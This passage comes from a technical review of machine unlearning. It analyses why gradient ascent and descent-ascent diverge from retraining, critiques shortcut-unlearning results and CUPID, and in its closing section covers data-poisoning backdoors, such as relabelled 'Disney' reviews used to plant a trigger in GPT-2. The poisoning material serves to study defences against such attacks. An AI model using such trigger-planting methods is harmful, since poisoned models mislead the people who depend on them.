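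$$w_{\text{orig}} = W\!\left(\frac{c}{\lambda n}\right), \qquad w_{\text{retr}} = W\!\left(\frac{c_R}{\lambda n_R}\right), \qquad w_{\text{DA}} = W\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{c_R}{n_R} - \frac{c_F}{n_F}\Big)\right).$$

$W$ is the Lambert W function, where $W(z)$ is the number $w$ that satisfies $we^w = z$. It grows slowly, from $W(0) = 0$ to $W(10) \approx 1.75$ and $W(1000) \approx 5.25$.

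The first two weights depend on how common the cue is in the data, and the third depends on how much more common it is in the retain set than in the forget set.

Suppose the cue appears in 90 of 900 retained examples and 10 of 100 forgotten examples. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the original weight is $W(100/10) = W(10)$ and the retrained weight is $W(90/9) = W(10)$, so both are about 1.75. Because the cue is equally common in the two sets, descent-ascent reduces its weight to $W(0) = 0$, whereas retraining leaves it unchanged.

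The table varies the number of forgotten examples with the cue and keeps the retain set the same.

| Forgotten examples with the cue | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 of 100 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 9 of 100 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 10 of 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 11 of 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 | No minimum |

With five or nine such examples, retraining would raise the weight slightly, because the cue is a little more common among the examples that remain. Descent-ascent lowers the weight, so every step towards its solution moves the model further from the retrained one. Stopping early doesn't help, and leaving the model unchanged would be better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens over a range of forget sets, which in this example runs from 1 to 10 forgotten examples with the cue.

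The last row differs because retraining would lower the weight, though by less than 0.01, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction. But it passes the target almost immediately, and the weight keeps falling without limit.

A weaker penalty widens the gap. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 10 forgotten examples with the cue, the original and retrained weights are both 5.25, while the descent-ascent weight is still 0. Alternating between ascent and descent makes little difference, because for small steps it leads to the same solution except that the penalty counts double.

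### How much should ascent count?

The collapse to zero depends heavily on averaging the two sets separately. This gives 100 forgotten examples the same total weight as 900 retained ones, so each forgotten example counts nine times as much as a retained one.

For the Spielberg reviews, the imbalance is much larger. All 100 of the user's reviews mention the name, but only 900 of the 9,900 retained reviews do. To fit the model, suppose every mention goes with praise. With $\rho = 1$, the objective has no minimum and the weight on the name falls without limit. If every review counts equally instead ($\rho = 100/9{,}900$), the weight settles at 1.61. Retraining, as calculated earlier, lowers it only from 1.75 to 1.69. Descent-ascent therefore overshoots by about as much as the correct change.

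Lowering $\rho$ therefore limits the damage. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) lowers it by taking smaller steps for ascent than for descent. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues accept that the right ratio could fix any one of their counterexamples, but reply that someone could construct a similar one for any other ratio.

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the exact effect of this weighting for linear regression, where the error is the squared difference between prediction and label. Let $r$ be the weight of one forgotten example relative to one retained example. For a single forgotten example, the difference between the predictions of descent-ascent and the retrained model is

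$$\text{gap} = \frac{r h}{1 - r h}\; e.$$

Here $e$ is the retrained model's prediction minus the correct label. The example's leverage, $h$, measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. If $rh$ reaches 1, the objective has no minimum. The same formula works for a group of identical forgotten examples if $h$ is the leverage of the whole group.

With 90 retained and 10 forgotten examples that have the cue, a correct label of 1 and the same penalty as before, the group's leverage is 0.1 and the retrained weight is 0.90, so $e = -0.1$. If every example counts equally ($r = 1$), the gap is about −0.01 and the cue keeps a weight of 0.89. If the two sets count equally ($r = 9$), the gap is −0.9 and the weight is again exactly 0. The cue can therefore be destroyed under losses other than the exponential loss.

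The formula also implies that a cue shared by many retained examples is fairly well protected from ascent at a fixed $r$, because leverage falls as more retained examples resemble the forgotten ones. But how far the change spreads to other predictions depends on a second quantity, cross-leverage, which can be large for retained examples with the same features. The gap disappears only when $r = 0$ or the retrained model already predicts the forgotten labels perfectly, so in a linear model the best amount of ascent is normally none.

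Leverage can be calculated before any unlearning, so it might help predict which retained examples unlearning will change most. In a test on a small language model, leverage scores partly predicted this, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49. They did about as well as simpler measures such as each example's error, and they did not predict how large the changes would be.

### Partial overlap and lasting damage

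Deleted and retained reviews often have related but not identical cues. For example, some might mention an Oscar and others an Academy Award. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues model this with two features, whose values are $(1, \epsilon)$ for every retained example in the group and $(\epsilon, 1)$ for every deleted one. The retained and deleted examples have nothing in common when $\epsilon = 0$ and are identical when $\epsilon = 1$.

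Only the retrained model has an exact solution here, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive bounds for the original model and the descent-ascent solution. They then check numerically when these bounds guarantee that the original model lies between the other two. They find that this happens over a wide range of overlaps, and that this range widens as the share of forgotten examples grows. Ascent can therefore move the model away from the retrained one even without perfect correlation.

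Further training on the retain set after gradient ascent can repair the linear classifier, whose loss has only one minimum. The paper's last example shows that this repair can fail for other models. It uses a nonlinear classifier with two weights and data at four positions on a line, with several identical examples at each position. The task is to forget two of the four examples at position 4.

| Position | Label | Original examples | Examples after deletion | Net weight in descent-ascent |
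|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The original model gets 13 of 14 examples right and misclassifies only the one at position 3. Retraining without the two forgotten examples keeps the same boundary, which is right for 11 of the remaining 12. In descent-ascent, however, the two forgotten examples exactly cancel the two retained ones at position 4, so only the 10 examples at the other three positions affect the objective. The method therefore selects a boundary that gets all 10 right but misclassifies the two retained examples at position 4.

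The error surface of this classifier has two valleys, and the two boundaries lie in different ones. Ordinary training only moves downhill, so further training on the retain set leaves the model in the worse valley. The example uses positions picked to produce this failure, so it doesn't show how often real networks get stuck this way.

The proofs by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues cover linear classifiers, and their worked example has two weights. They name the simplicity of their models as a main limitation. For real networks, the evidence comes from experiments. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates this work when it describes it as a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails in overparameterised networks.

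### Tests on image classifiers

They ran these experiments with ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They tried gradient ascent with 35 combinations of settings and descent-ascent with 48. For each combination, they unlearned the same images from 100 separately trained models and compared the results with 100 retrained models.

The comparison uses a score from *Attribute-to-Delete* called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin is a measure of how strongly a model favours the correct class of an image over the others. For each image, the 100 retrained models give one distribution of margins and the 100 unlearned models give another. The score sorts the margins into 20 bins and computes

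$$\mathrm{KLoM} = \sum_{b} p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{q_b},$$

where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin $b$. An empty bin gets a share of 0.00001 if the other distribution has models in it. A score of 0 means that the two distributions match. If they have no bins in common, the score is close to its maximum of about 12. If half the retrained models fall into each of two bins and all the unlearned ones fall into the first, it is about 5.

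This is more demanding than comparing average accuracy, because an image counts as unlearned only if the models treat it as retrained models would. It is also harder to game than some membership tests. *Attribute-to-Delete* found that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect result on one such test by using steps so large that accuracy on new images fell by 20%. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the scores in each group of images, so a few badly handled images are enough to make a result poor.

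Three of the nine forget sets were random, with 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six contained images with similar influence, meaning that training on them changed the models' predictions on other images in related ways. To find these images, *Attribute-to-Delete* had estimated the influence of every training image on every other and picked out the main patterns.

Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. The details depended on the forget set:

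- For 10 random images, some runs of gradient ascent appeared to succeed, but only with the right step size and number of epochs.
- For larger random sets, some runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set, at a significant cost elsewhere.
- For images with the strongest pattern of influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- For images with the second strongest pattern, some runs of descent-ascent made progress without breaking the model. They used about 25% of the computation of retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

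The success with 10 images is partly misleading, because a company without retrained models to compare against couldn't tell which of the 35 combinations had worked. SCRUB mostly stayed close to the original model in these experiments. *Attribute-to-Delete* also found that SCRUB was very sensitive to the step size. On one forget set, the workable step sizes spanned less than a factor of ten.

The paper's accuracy figures show how uneven the damage can be. For each forget set, the paper reports the settings that brought results on that set closest to those from retraining.

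| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| 500 random images | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 100 images, strongest pattern | 88.1% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 500 images, strongest pattern | 84.2% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 100 images, second pattern | 88.3% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 images, second pattern | 10.9% | 85.4% | 88.5% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so gradient ascent ruined the model in the last case. High accuracy elsewhere in the table doesn't mean that unlearning worked, since a method that barely changes the model also preserves its accuracy.

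Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest that images with a common pattern of influence all push the model in the same direction, so ascent on them disturbs its decisions more widely. In a random set, the pushes partly cancel out. This is their intuition, which they have not proved. If they are right, 100 reviews that share a strong cue would probably behave more like the images with a common pattern than like a random set. But nobody checked whether those images shared a shortcut, and correlation between two sets of images can have many other sources, including the features that define the class.

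In two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and to a lesser extent Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), so many images resemble each other that the original and retrained models hardly differ on the forget set. Almost any unlearning method that changes the model very little therefore seems to work. A test on film reviews that nearly all share the same cues and opinions could have the same flaw.

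Gradient ascent also broke the sentiment classifier in the "comedy" experiment by Qin and colleagues, leaving it no better than chance even on unrelated film reviews.

### Attempts to make ascent safer

Several papers from 2026 try to limit the harm caused by interference between the forget and retain sets. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the forget and retain gradients were aligned. The alignment was weak when they removed a whole class and strong when they removed a random 10% of the images. This is another reason not to judge a method for deleting individual reviews by how well it forgets a class.

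Their method, ROSU, removes the overlap before each forgetting step. If $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the two gradients, it moves the model along

$$q = g_F - \frac{g_F \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\; g_R.$$

A small step along the part of the forget-set gradient that is orthogonal to the retain-set gradient raises the forget-set error and leaves the retain-set error nearly unchanged. Forgetting is slower than with the full forget-set gradient. For steps of the same length, the forget-set error rises 87% as much when the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, and only 17% as much at 10 degrees. ROSU combines these steps with training on the retain set.

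The table shows results for a random 10% of CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of the forget set that a membership test classified as never having been in the training data.

| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Classified as never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.99% | 95.11% | 94.38% | 11.61% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.30% | 64.18% | 60.74% | 4.27% |
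| ROSU | 99.84% | 95.13% | 94.29% | 7.88% |

Gradient ascent's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 40 points between runs in each accuracy column. ROSU matched the retrained model's accuracy almost exactly, so ascent can work on random images if it avoids the retain gradient. However, the membership test still detected more traces of the deleted images than it did after retraining. ROSU also doesn't supply the missing targets, because someone still has to tune the size of the forgetting step.

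Avoiding the overlap is also not always possible. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that wherever forgetting and retention conflict strongly along a direction in the weights, any step that helps one must hurt the other. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* therefore uses a method that first forgets the target while protecting only the less related retained examples, then tries to restore accuracy on the closely related ones.

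Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent steps. They train the model further on the forget set, so that it memorises those examples even better, then move the weights back to the original model and past it in the same direction. This is more stable than ascent because ordinary training slows down as the error falls. But when the amount of extra training is small, the weights end up moving in the same direction as in gradient ascent. If the extra training strengthens the link between Spielberg's name and praise, the reversal should weaken it, and someone still has to decide how far to move the weights.

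A similar error on the forget set doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In one experiment in *Loss is Not Behavior*, four methods removed a class of handwritten digits, and all ended with zero accuracy and nearly the same error on that class. Yet the distance between their outputs and the retrained model's differed by a factor of more than 50. SimNPO, a variant of descent-ascent that gives less weight to examples whose error is already high, came closest to the retrained model. With the settings used, this weighting had almost eliminated the ascent.

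Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt methods that are not designed to worsen predictions on the forget set. These include methods based on influence functions, which estimate how the deleted examples changed the weights and reverse that change, and certified methods, which have a mathematical guarantee. The researchers also suggest adding noise during unlearning, or rewinding the model to an earlier point in training and continuing without the forget set. Rewinding needs either a lot of storage for earlier versions of the model or a lot of computation.

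They see a privacy problem in repairing gradient ascent, because a company has to examine the retained data again to find out which cues it shares with the data being removed. In the Spielberg example, a request to delete one user's reviews would lead the company to analyse 900 reviews by people who had not asked for any deletion.

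## When a model forgets the shortcut instead of the class

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues showed that gradient ascent can erase a cue that retraining would keep, at least in a linear model. Kwon and colleagues report something similar in real image classifiers. When they used standard methods to make biased classifiers forget a class, the classifiers seemed to lose the background cue instead and still recognised much of the class. They call this failure shortcut unlearning. Their results clearly show that the methods failed to make the classifiers forget the class, but give weaker evidence that the classifiers forgot the shortcut.

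### Three biased datasets

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) links actions to places. Kwon and colleagues built the third dataset, Biased NICO++, from a larger collection. They chose a common setting for each of six animals, such as grass for cows and rocks for lizards, and heavily over-sampled images with that setting. They state that 99.5% of the training images in each dataset are bias-aligned, and that the test sets contain equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images.

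The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each dataset for ten epochs. They then picked one class at random and tried to remove it with eight methods, including gradient ascent, random relabelling, SalUn and their own method, CUPID. Every method ran for one epoch with the same learning rate. They also retrained a model without the class for comparison.

### How much of the class was left

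The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class in Waterbirds, where the target is 0%.

| Method | Training average | Training, bias-aligned | Training, bias-conflicting | Test average | Test, bias-aligned | Test, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.0% | 36.4% | 7.2% | 23.5% | 45.2% | 1.8% |
| Random labels | 18.2% | 19.1% | 1.5% | 9.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| SalUn | 37.1% | 38.1% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 27.7% | 2.4% |
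| CUPID | 6.9% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.0% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon and colleagues report the average, the accuracy of the group that the model recognises better, and the gap between the two groups. The other group's accuracy follows by subtraction. For gradient ascent on the test data,

$$45.18 - 43.37 = 1.81, \qquad \frac{45.18 + 1.81}{2} \approx 23.5.$$

After ascent, the model still recognised almost half of one group and practically none of the other, so the 23.5% average is a misleading measure of how much of the class ascent removed.

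The same figures reveal the mix of images in the training data. If a share $s$ of the forgotten class belongs to the group with the lower accuracy, then after ascent

$$36.41 - 29.17\,s = 34.96,$$

so $s$ is about 5%. The results for the other methods give the same share. The Waterbirds training data therefore seem to have been 95% bias-aligned, as in the standard version, and not 99.5%. The calculation also identifies the better-recognised group in the training data as the bias-aligned one, because it makes up 95% of the images. The table assumes that this holds for the test data too.

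For BAR and Biased NICO++, the training results do fit a share of 99.5%, but so do nearly all the test averages, which should have given the two groups equal weight. Weighting the groups equally gives these averages on the test data:

| Method | BAR | Biased NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 18% |
| Random labels | 23% | 18% |
| CUPID | 2% | 7% |

Relabelling is not consistently better than ascent under strong bias. On the BAR training data, relabelling with random labels left 25.0% accuracy on the forgotten class and ascent left 58.6%. On Biased NICO++ the order was reversed, with 28.7% after relabelling and 22.3% after ascent.

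The results have no error bars. Every single-group test accuracy on Waterbirds is a multiple of 1/166, so each group probably had 166 images. If so, the 1.8% accuracy after gradient ascent is three images, and the model still recognises 20 bias-aligned images after CUPID, compared with 31 after random labels. A different random seed could change a difference of that size.

### Why Kwon and colleagues blame the shortcut

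In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon and colleagues first confirmed that their network learned the bias-aligned images before the bias-conflicting ones. They then ran gradient ascent and tracked the "forgetting loss" on each group. It became much larger in magnitude on the bias-conflicting images, so they concluded that the model forgets these easily and the bias-aligned ones with difficulty.

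They also report that the loss on bias-conflicting images fell sharply during unlearning and that accuracy on them rose, although these images were part of the class to be forgotten. A linear probe they trained to read the background from the model's internal representations was significantly less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original.

Their explanation is that ascent first removes the most prominent pattern in the forget set, which in a biased dataset is the background, not the bird. A model that no longer uses a land background as evidence against a waterbird would then do better on waterbirds photographed on land. Ascent can weaken a shortcut, and *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses it to make a bird classifier rely less on the bird's pose.

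But the two claims about the bias-conflicting images are hard to reconcile. If the model forgets these images easily, its predictions for them should get worse, not better. Both descriptions of the loss could be accurate if the loss on these images started high and stayed above the other group's as it fell. The high loss would then mean that the model had never learned these images well, and it would be weak evidence of how easily the model forgets them.

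Another possible explanation is that the loss falls while the shortcut weakens, then rises as the class disappears. The plotted "forgetting loss" might also be the negative of the usual error, which is what gradient ascent minimises. In that case, a sharp fall would mean worse predictions. The original model's accuracy on each group would help settle the question, but the results tables don't include it.

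### Did the model lose the shortcut?

An invented example shows what each explanation predicts. Suppose the forgotten class is waterbirds, and the model adds up evidence on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of "waterbird". The bird adds 1, a water background adds 3, and a land background subtracts 3. The table shows the probability of "waterbird" before and after two possible changes to the model.

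| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 12% |
| Background cue erased, bird still recognised | 73% | 73% |
| Background cue kept, 4 subtracted from every score | 50% | 0.2% |

Erasing the cue matches Kwon and colleagues' explanation, since predictions improve for waterbirds on land. But the measured test accuracies after ascent, 45% and 2%, are much closer to the last row. A model that had stopped using the background would be about equally accurate on the two groups, so the 43-point gap suggests that the background still mattered a great deal. The cue may have weakened while the model also became less likely to predict the class in general.

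Ascent improved test accuracy on waterbirds on land only if the original model's accuracy on them was below 2%. That is possible, but *Association Restoration Test* measured a worst-group accuracy of 11.8% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

Kwon and colleagues also made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each prediction. After unlearning with most of the existing methods, the heatmaps still highlighted the background. The researchers present this as another failure of those methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods had erased the shortcut.

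The probe is the best evidence that the model lost the shortcut, but it lacks two comparisons. The first is with a retrained model, which *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses as the reference for judging internal representations. Removing every waterbird also removes the link between water and the label "waterbird" from the training data, so a retrained model might also represent the background less clearly. In that case, a less accurate probe would not be a sign of failure.

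The other missing comparison is a probe for the class. In shortcut unlearning, the model keeps what it knows of the class, but Kwon and colleagues' probe only tested for the background. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, did probe for the class, on CIFAR-10 without any added bias. After random relabelling, the model never gave the forgotten label to test images of that class, yet a linear probe recognised 92% of them, compared with 67% after descent-ascent and 77% after retraining. A model can therefore keep a lot of information about a forgotten class without a planted shortcut, so a probe that still finds the class is not specific evidence of shortcut unlearning.

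Deliberate attempts to remove the Waterbirds shortcut have had little effect on the model's internal representations. *Association Restoration Test* adapted four unlearning methods to target the link between bird and background, and tested them alongside three standard methods for reducing shortcuts. Within each class of bird, a linear probe identified the background with 85.0% accuracy in the original model and 84.6% on average after the seven methods.

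The study then tripled the remaining background signal in each image's representation and reran the model's original final layer. For the method based on descent-ascent, accuracy on the worst group fell from 38.9% to 10.7%, close to its level before unlearning. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. These methods had a different objective from class forgetting, so this isn't a failed replication of Kwon and colleagues' probe, but the result does make it more surprising that one epoch of ascent against a class would erase the background as a side effect.

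### How CUPID works

CUPID (Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement) is a form of gradient ascent that treats two kinds of image and two kinds of weight differently. It does not need the retain set or background labels.

CUPID first measures how sensitive the model's error on each image is to a small change in the weights. Let $\theta_o$ be the original weights, $L(\theta, x_i)$ the error on image $x_i$ and $\eta$ a small step size. The method takes one step in the direction that raises the error fastest and records the increase, which Kwon and colleagues call sharpness:

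$$\theta_{\text{adv}} = \theta_o + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_o, x_i)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta_o, x_i)\rVert}, \qquad \omega(x_i) = L(\theta_{\text{adv}}, x_i) - L(\theta_o, x_i).$$

For a small step, $\omega(x_i) \approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta_o, x_i)\rVert$, so sharpness mostly reflects the size of the image's gradient, which grows with the probability of the wrong label. In the invented example, that probability is 88% for a waterbird on land and 2% for one on water, so, other things equal, the gradient for the bird on land is about 50 times as large.

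CUPID then splits the forget set in two. The 5% of images with the highest sharpness form the "causal" set, which should contain those that the model recognises by the bird, and the rest form the "bias" set. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the split is imperfect. If only 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting, they can make up at most a tenth of the causal set.

Kwon and colleagues found that a 5% set worked better than a smaller, purer one, and suggest that including some easier images makes the gradient more stable. But 5% is also the actual share of bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds, which might be a simpler explanation if they tuned the threshold on that dataset.

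Next, CUPID chooses the weights that matter most for the causal set. A weight $\theta_{o,i}$ belongs to the "causal pathway" if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{o,i}^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{causal set}}\big[H(\theta_o,x)_{ii}\big] \ge \tau_p.$$

$H_{ii}$ measures the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. The left side comes from older work on shrinking networks and estimates how much the error would rise if the weight were set to zero. The threshold $\tau_p$ puts half the weights in the causal pathway and the other half in the bias pathway.

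The last step splits the gradient. Let $g_f$ be the gradient over the whole forget set and $g_c$ the average gradient over the causal set. CUPID computes

$$g_{\text{proj}} = \frac{g_f\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c, \qquad g_{\text{bias}} = g_f - g_{\text{proj}},$$

and updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,\omega\, g_{\text{proj}}\odot m + g_{\text{bias}}\odot(1-m)\,\big].$$

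Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m$ is 1 for weights in the causal pathway and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The update moves causal-pathway weights only along the part of the gradient that agrees with the causal set, with larger steps for sharper images, and moves bias-pathway weights along the remainder. CUPID raises the error through both pathways rather than protecting the shortcut, because accuracy on the forgotten class should fall to zero whatever the background.

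### What the ablations show

To see which parts matter, Kwon and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured accuracy on the Waterbirds training data.

| Version | Forgotten class | Retained class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.0% | 99.8% |
| With the forget set split | 20.4% | 91.3% |
| With the choice of weights added | 14.6% | 99.5% |
| With separate updates added (full CUPID) | 6.9% | 99.9% |

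Each component seems to help, but the two middle rows contain at least one mistake. For the version that only splits the forget set, the paper reports 14.58% as the higher of the two group accuracies and 20.38% as the average, but an average cannot exceed the higher value. The row below has the same problem.

In further ablations on the test data, accuracy on the forgotten class was 6.0% with both parts of the gradient, 12.8% with only the causal part, and 17.7% with only the bias part. Removing the weighting by sharpness raised it from 6.0% to 17.8%, compared with 23.5% for plain ascent. Most of CUPID's advantage over ascent on these data therefore disappears without that weighting.

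CUPID may have done better partly because it changed the model more than the other methods did. All the methods ran for one epoch at the same learning rate, and the implementation details list no separate tuning for the competing methods. CUPID also had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the retained classes in the BAR and Biased NICO++ test data. On BAR it was 88.2%, compared with 90.6% for ascent and 93.8% for retraining. A fairer comparison would tune every method to the same retained accuracy and then compare what each had forgotten.

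Another problem with Waterbirds is that it has only two classes. A model retrained without one of them is trained on a single label and can assign it to every bird, which gives 100% accuracy on the retained class and 0% on the forgotten one. Longer gradient ascent would probably give the same result, since pushing images away from "waterbird" pushes them towards "landbird".

A much simpler change would have the same effect. The final layer of a classifier usually adds a fixed offset to each class's score. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted 15 from the offset of one CIFAR-10 class and left all other weights alone. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to 0%, and accuracy on the others rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. They present this as a warning about the tests, not as a serious unlearning method.

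On Waterbirds, a large enough subtraction would match retraining on every accuracy figure that Kwon and colleagues report, including the gap between groups, and would beat CUPID. Only their membership test could distinguish the subtraction from retraining, and CUPID did not do especially well on that test. It scored 18.2 on the Waterbirds training data (lower is better), compared with 18.5 for ascent, 17.9 for random labels and 12.3 for retraining. CUPID is clearly better than the other methods at making a model stop using a label under these settings, but that is not strong evidence that it removes the influence of the data.

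### If the request covers only some of the images

If someone asked to delete only 100 photographs of waterbirds on water, zero accuracy on them would be the wrong target, as with the film reviews. Even the 36% accuracy that ascent left on bias-aligned training images, which was too high for forgetting the whole class, would be far too low for these photographs.

A method that weakens the shortcut but keeps the class fails at class forgetting because the class remains, but it fails at a request to forget only 100 photographs because it has weakened the shortcut. If gradient ascent does weaken the most prominent shared pattern first, using it to remove a user's 100 Spielberg reviews could make the classifier rely less on the name than one retrained without them would. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, but their experiments make it plausible.

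### Related evidence from text

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the study, with text or otherwise, since it came out in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. The closest text experiment is again the one on ToxiGen in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. The researchers first trained RoBERTa, a language model, on data in which every sentence mentioning LGBTQ people had the label "normal", including the toxic ones. They then tried to make it forget the mislabelled toxic sentences and keep the harmless sentences about the same people.

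The table shows how often the models classified new toxic and harmless sentences as "normal", which is correct only for the harmless ones. The last column shows accuracy on all other sentences.

| Method | Toxic, same group | Harmless, same group | Accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| More training on the retain set | 47.7% | 92.4% | 84.7% |
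| Gradient ascent | 43.8% | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| SalUn | 12.4% | 57.6% | 81.1% |

Ascent lowered the share of "normal" answers by 34 points for the toxic sentences and 29 points for the harmless ones, so it barely helped the model tell the two apart, as one would expect if the model had mainly lost the link between the group and the label "normal". More training on the retain set reduced the error on toxic sentences almost as much and left answers on the harmless ones nearly unchanged. The effect of ascent looks like a text version of forgetting the shortcut. But ascent also lowered accuracy on other sentences, so part of the change was general damage, and the forget set was a mislabelled part of a class rather than a whole class.

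Another text experiment did remove a whole class. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) made classifiers of hospital notes stop predicting one disease category. They scored each word by how specific it was to that category and how often it occurred there, then changed only the model's representations of the top-scoring words. This left an F1 score of 0.276 on the forgotten category, where 0 means the model never predicts it correctly. Retraining the final layer as well lowered the score to 0.0004.

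Changing a class's most telling words was therefore not enough to remove the class. However, the experiment did not separate shortcuts from genuine evidence, because a score based on word counts would pick out the name of the disease as readily as the name of a doctor who happened to treat it often.

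## Trigger words planted in sentiment data

In the ToxiGen experiment, the researchers created the link between a group and a label themselves, but harmless sentences in the retain set also supported it. Security researchers build cleaner tests by altering some training examples so that the model links a chosen word or pattern, called a trigger, to a chosen output. They then check whether unlearning those examples removes the link. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call such a link a hidden "shortcut".

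### What a trigger can test

With a natural cue such as Spielberg's name, a retrained model still learns the link from the reviews that stay in the training data. Suppose instead that someone plants a made-up word in 100 reviews, all labelled positive, and the company later deletes exactly those 100. No other review contains the word, so the retrained model has no learned association between the word and either label. The table shows what a classifier would predict from the cue alone if half of all reviews are positive.

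| Cue | Before deletion | Retrained without 100 of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's name, in 1,000 reviews | 95% positive | 95% positive |
| Planted word, in 100 reviews | 100% positive | 50% positive |

A model has failed to unlearn the planted word if it still reacts to it, but it can correctly keep reacting to Spielberg's name. The planted word also partly solves the missing-targets problem, because adding it to a new review should leave the prediction unchanged, and the company can check this without retraining anything. But a trigger only tests whether a method can remove a link that nothing else supports, so a method could pass and still damage the cues that deleted and retained reviews share.

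### The film-review experiment

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the ordinary word "Disney" as the trigger. They changed the labels of all 355 reviews containing it among the 25,000 IMDb training reviews, about 1.5% of the data, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights (the matching numbers are a coincidence) for ten epochs. They then checked whether the trigger worked on 58 test reviews that contain the word. Deleting the 355 reviews leaves no training review that mentions Disney, although GPT-2 would still have learned the word in pretraining.

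The unlearning methods received the complete list of altered reviews and could use about a tenth of the original computation, which here meant one epoch. The paper covers eight methods and charts six of them for this test:

- further training on the retain set
- the same training with random noise added to each step
- further training of only the last few layers
- restarting the last few layers from random weights and training them again
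- gradient ascent
- NegGrad+, the common form of descent-ascent

None of them matched retraining.

Gradient ascent reduced the effect of altered training images on a ResNet-18 image classifier, but it did not reduce the effect of trigger words on GPT-2. Whenever ascent helped the ResNet-18, test accuracy fell by well over 10%. The image attack also had no trigger. It made small changes to training images so that the model would misclassify one particular test image, and even before any unlearning, it failed on about 70% of the test images the researchers tried. The different results may therefore come from the kind of attack as much as from the difference between images and text.

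The comparison between two versions of GPT-2 has a similar problem, because the attack and the output format changed together. One version had a classification head, an added layer that chooses between the two labels, and the other gave its answer as the next word of a text. Noisy training and restarting the last layers both helped in the first version and failed in the second. But the first version was tested with random noise added to the reviews, which is a separate test of removal, and only the second was tested with the trigger word.

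GPT-2's written output helps explain one extreme result. After the researchers restarted the last layers, the model's test accuracy was 0% and the trigger's success rate was 100%. A classifier with two labels would score 0% only if it got every review wrong, but GPT-2 chose its next token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it could also score 0% by failing to name a sentiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that the restart badly damaged its ability to generate text. They judge removal by how often the model misclassifies reviews with the trigger, so a model that writes nonsense gets the same score as one that still responds to the trigger.

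The test is also fairly coarse because each of the 58 reviews accounts for 1.7 percentage points, although the results are averages over five runs. GPT-2 processed at most 128 tokens of each review, so it would have missed the trigger word in many longer ones. The researchers say that a higher limit would have made the trigger much more effective.

### Why further training misses the trigger

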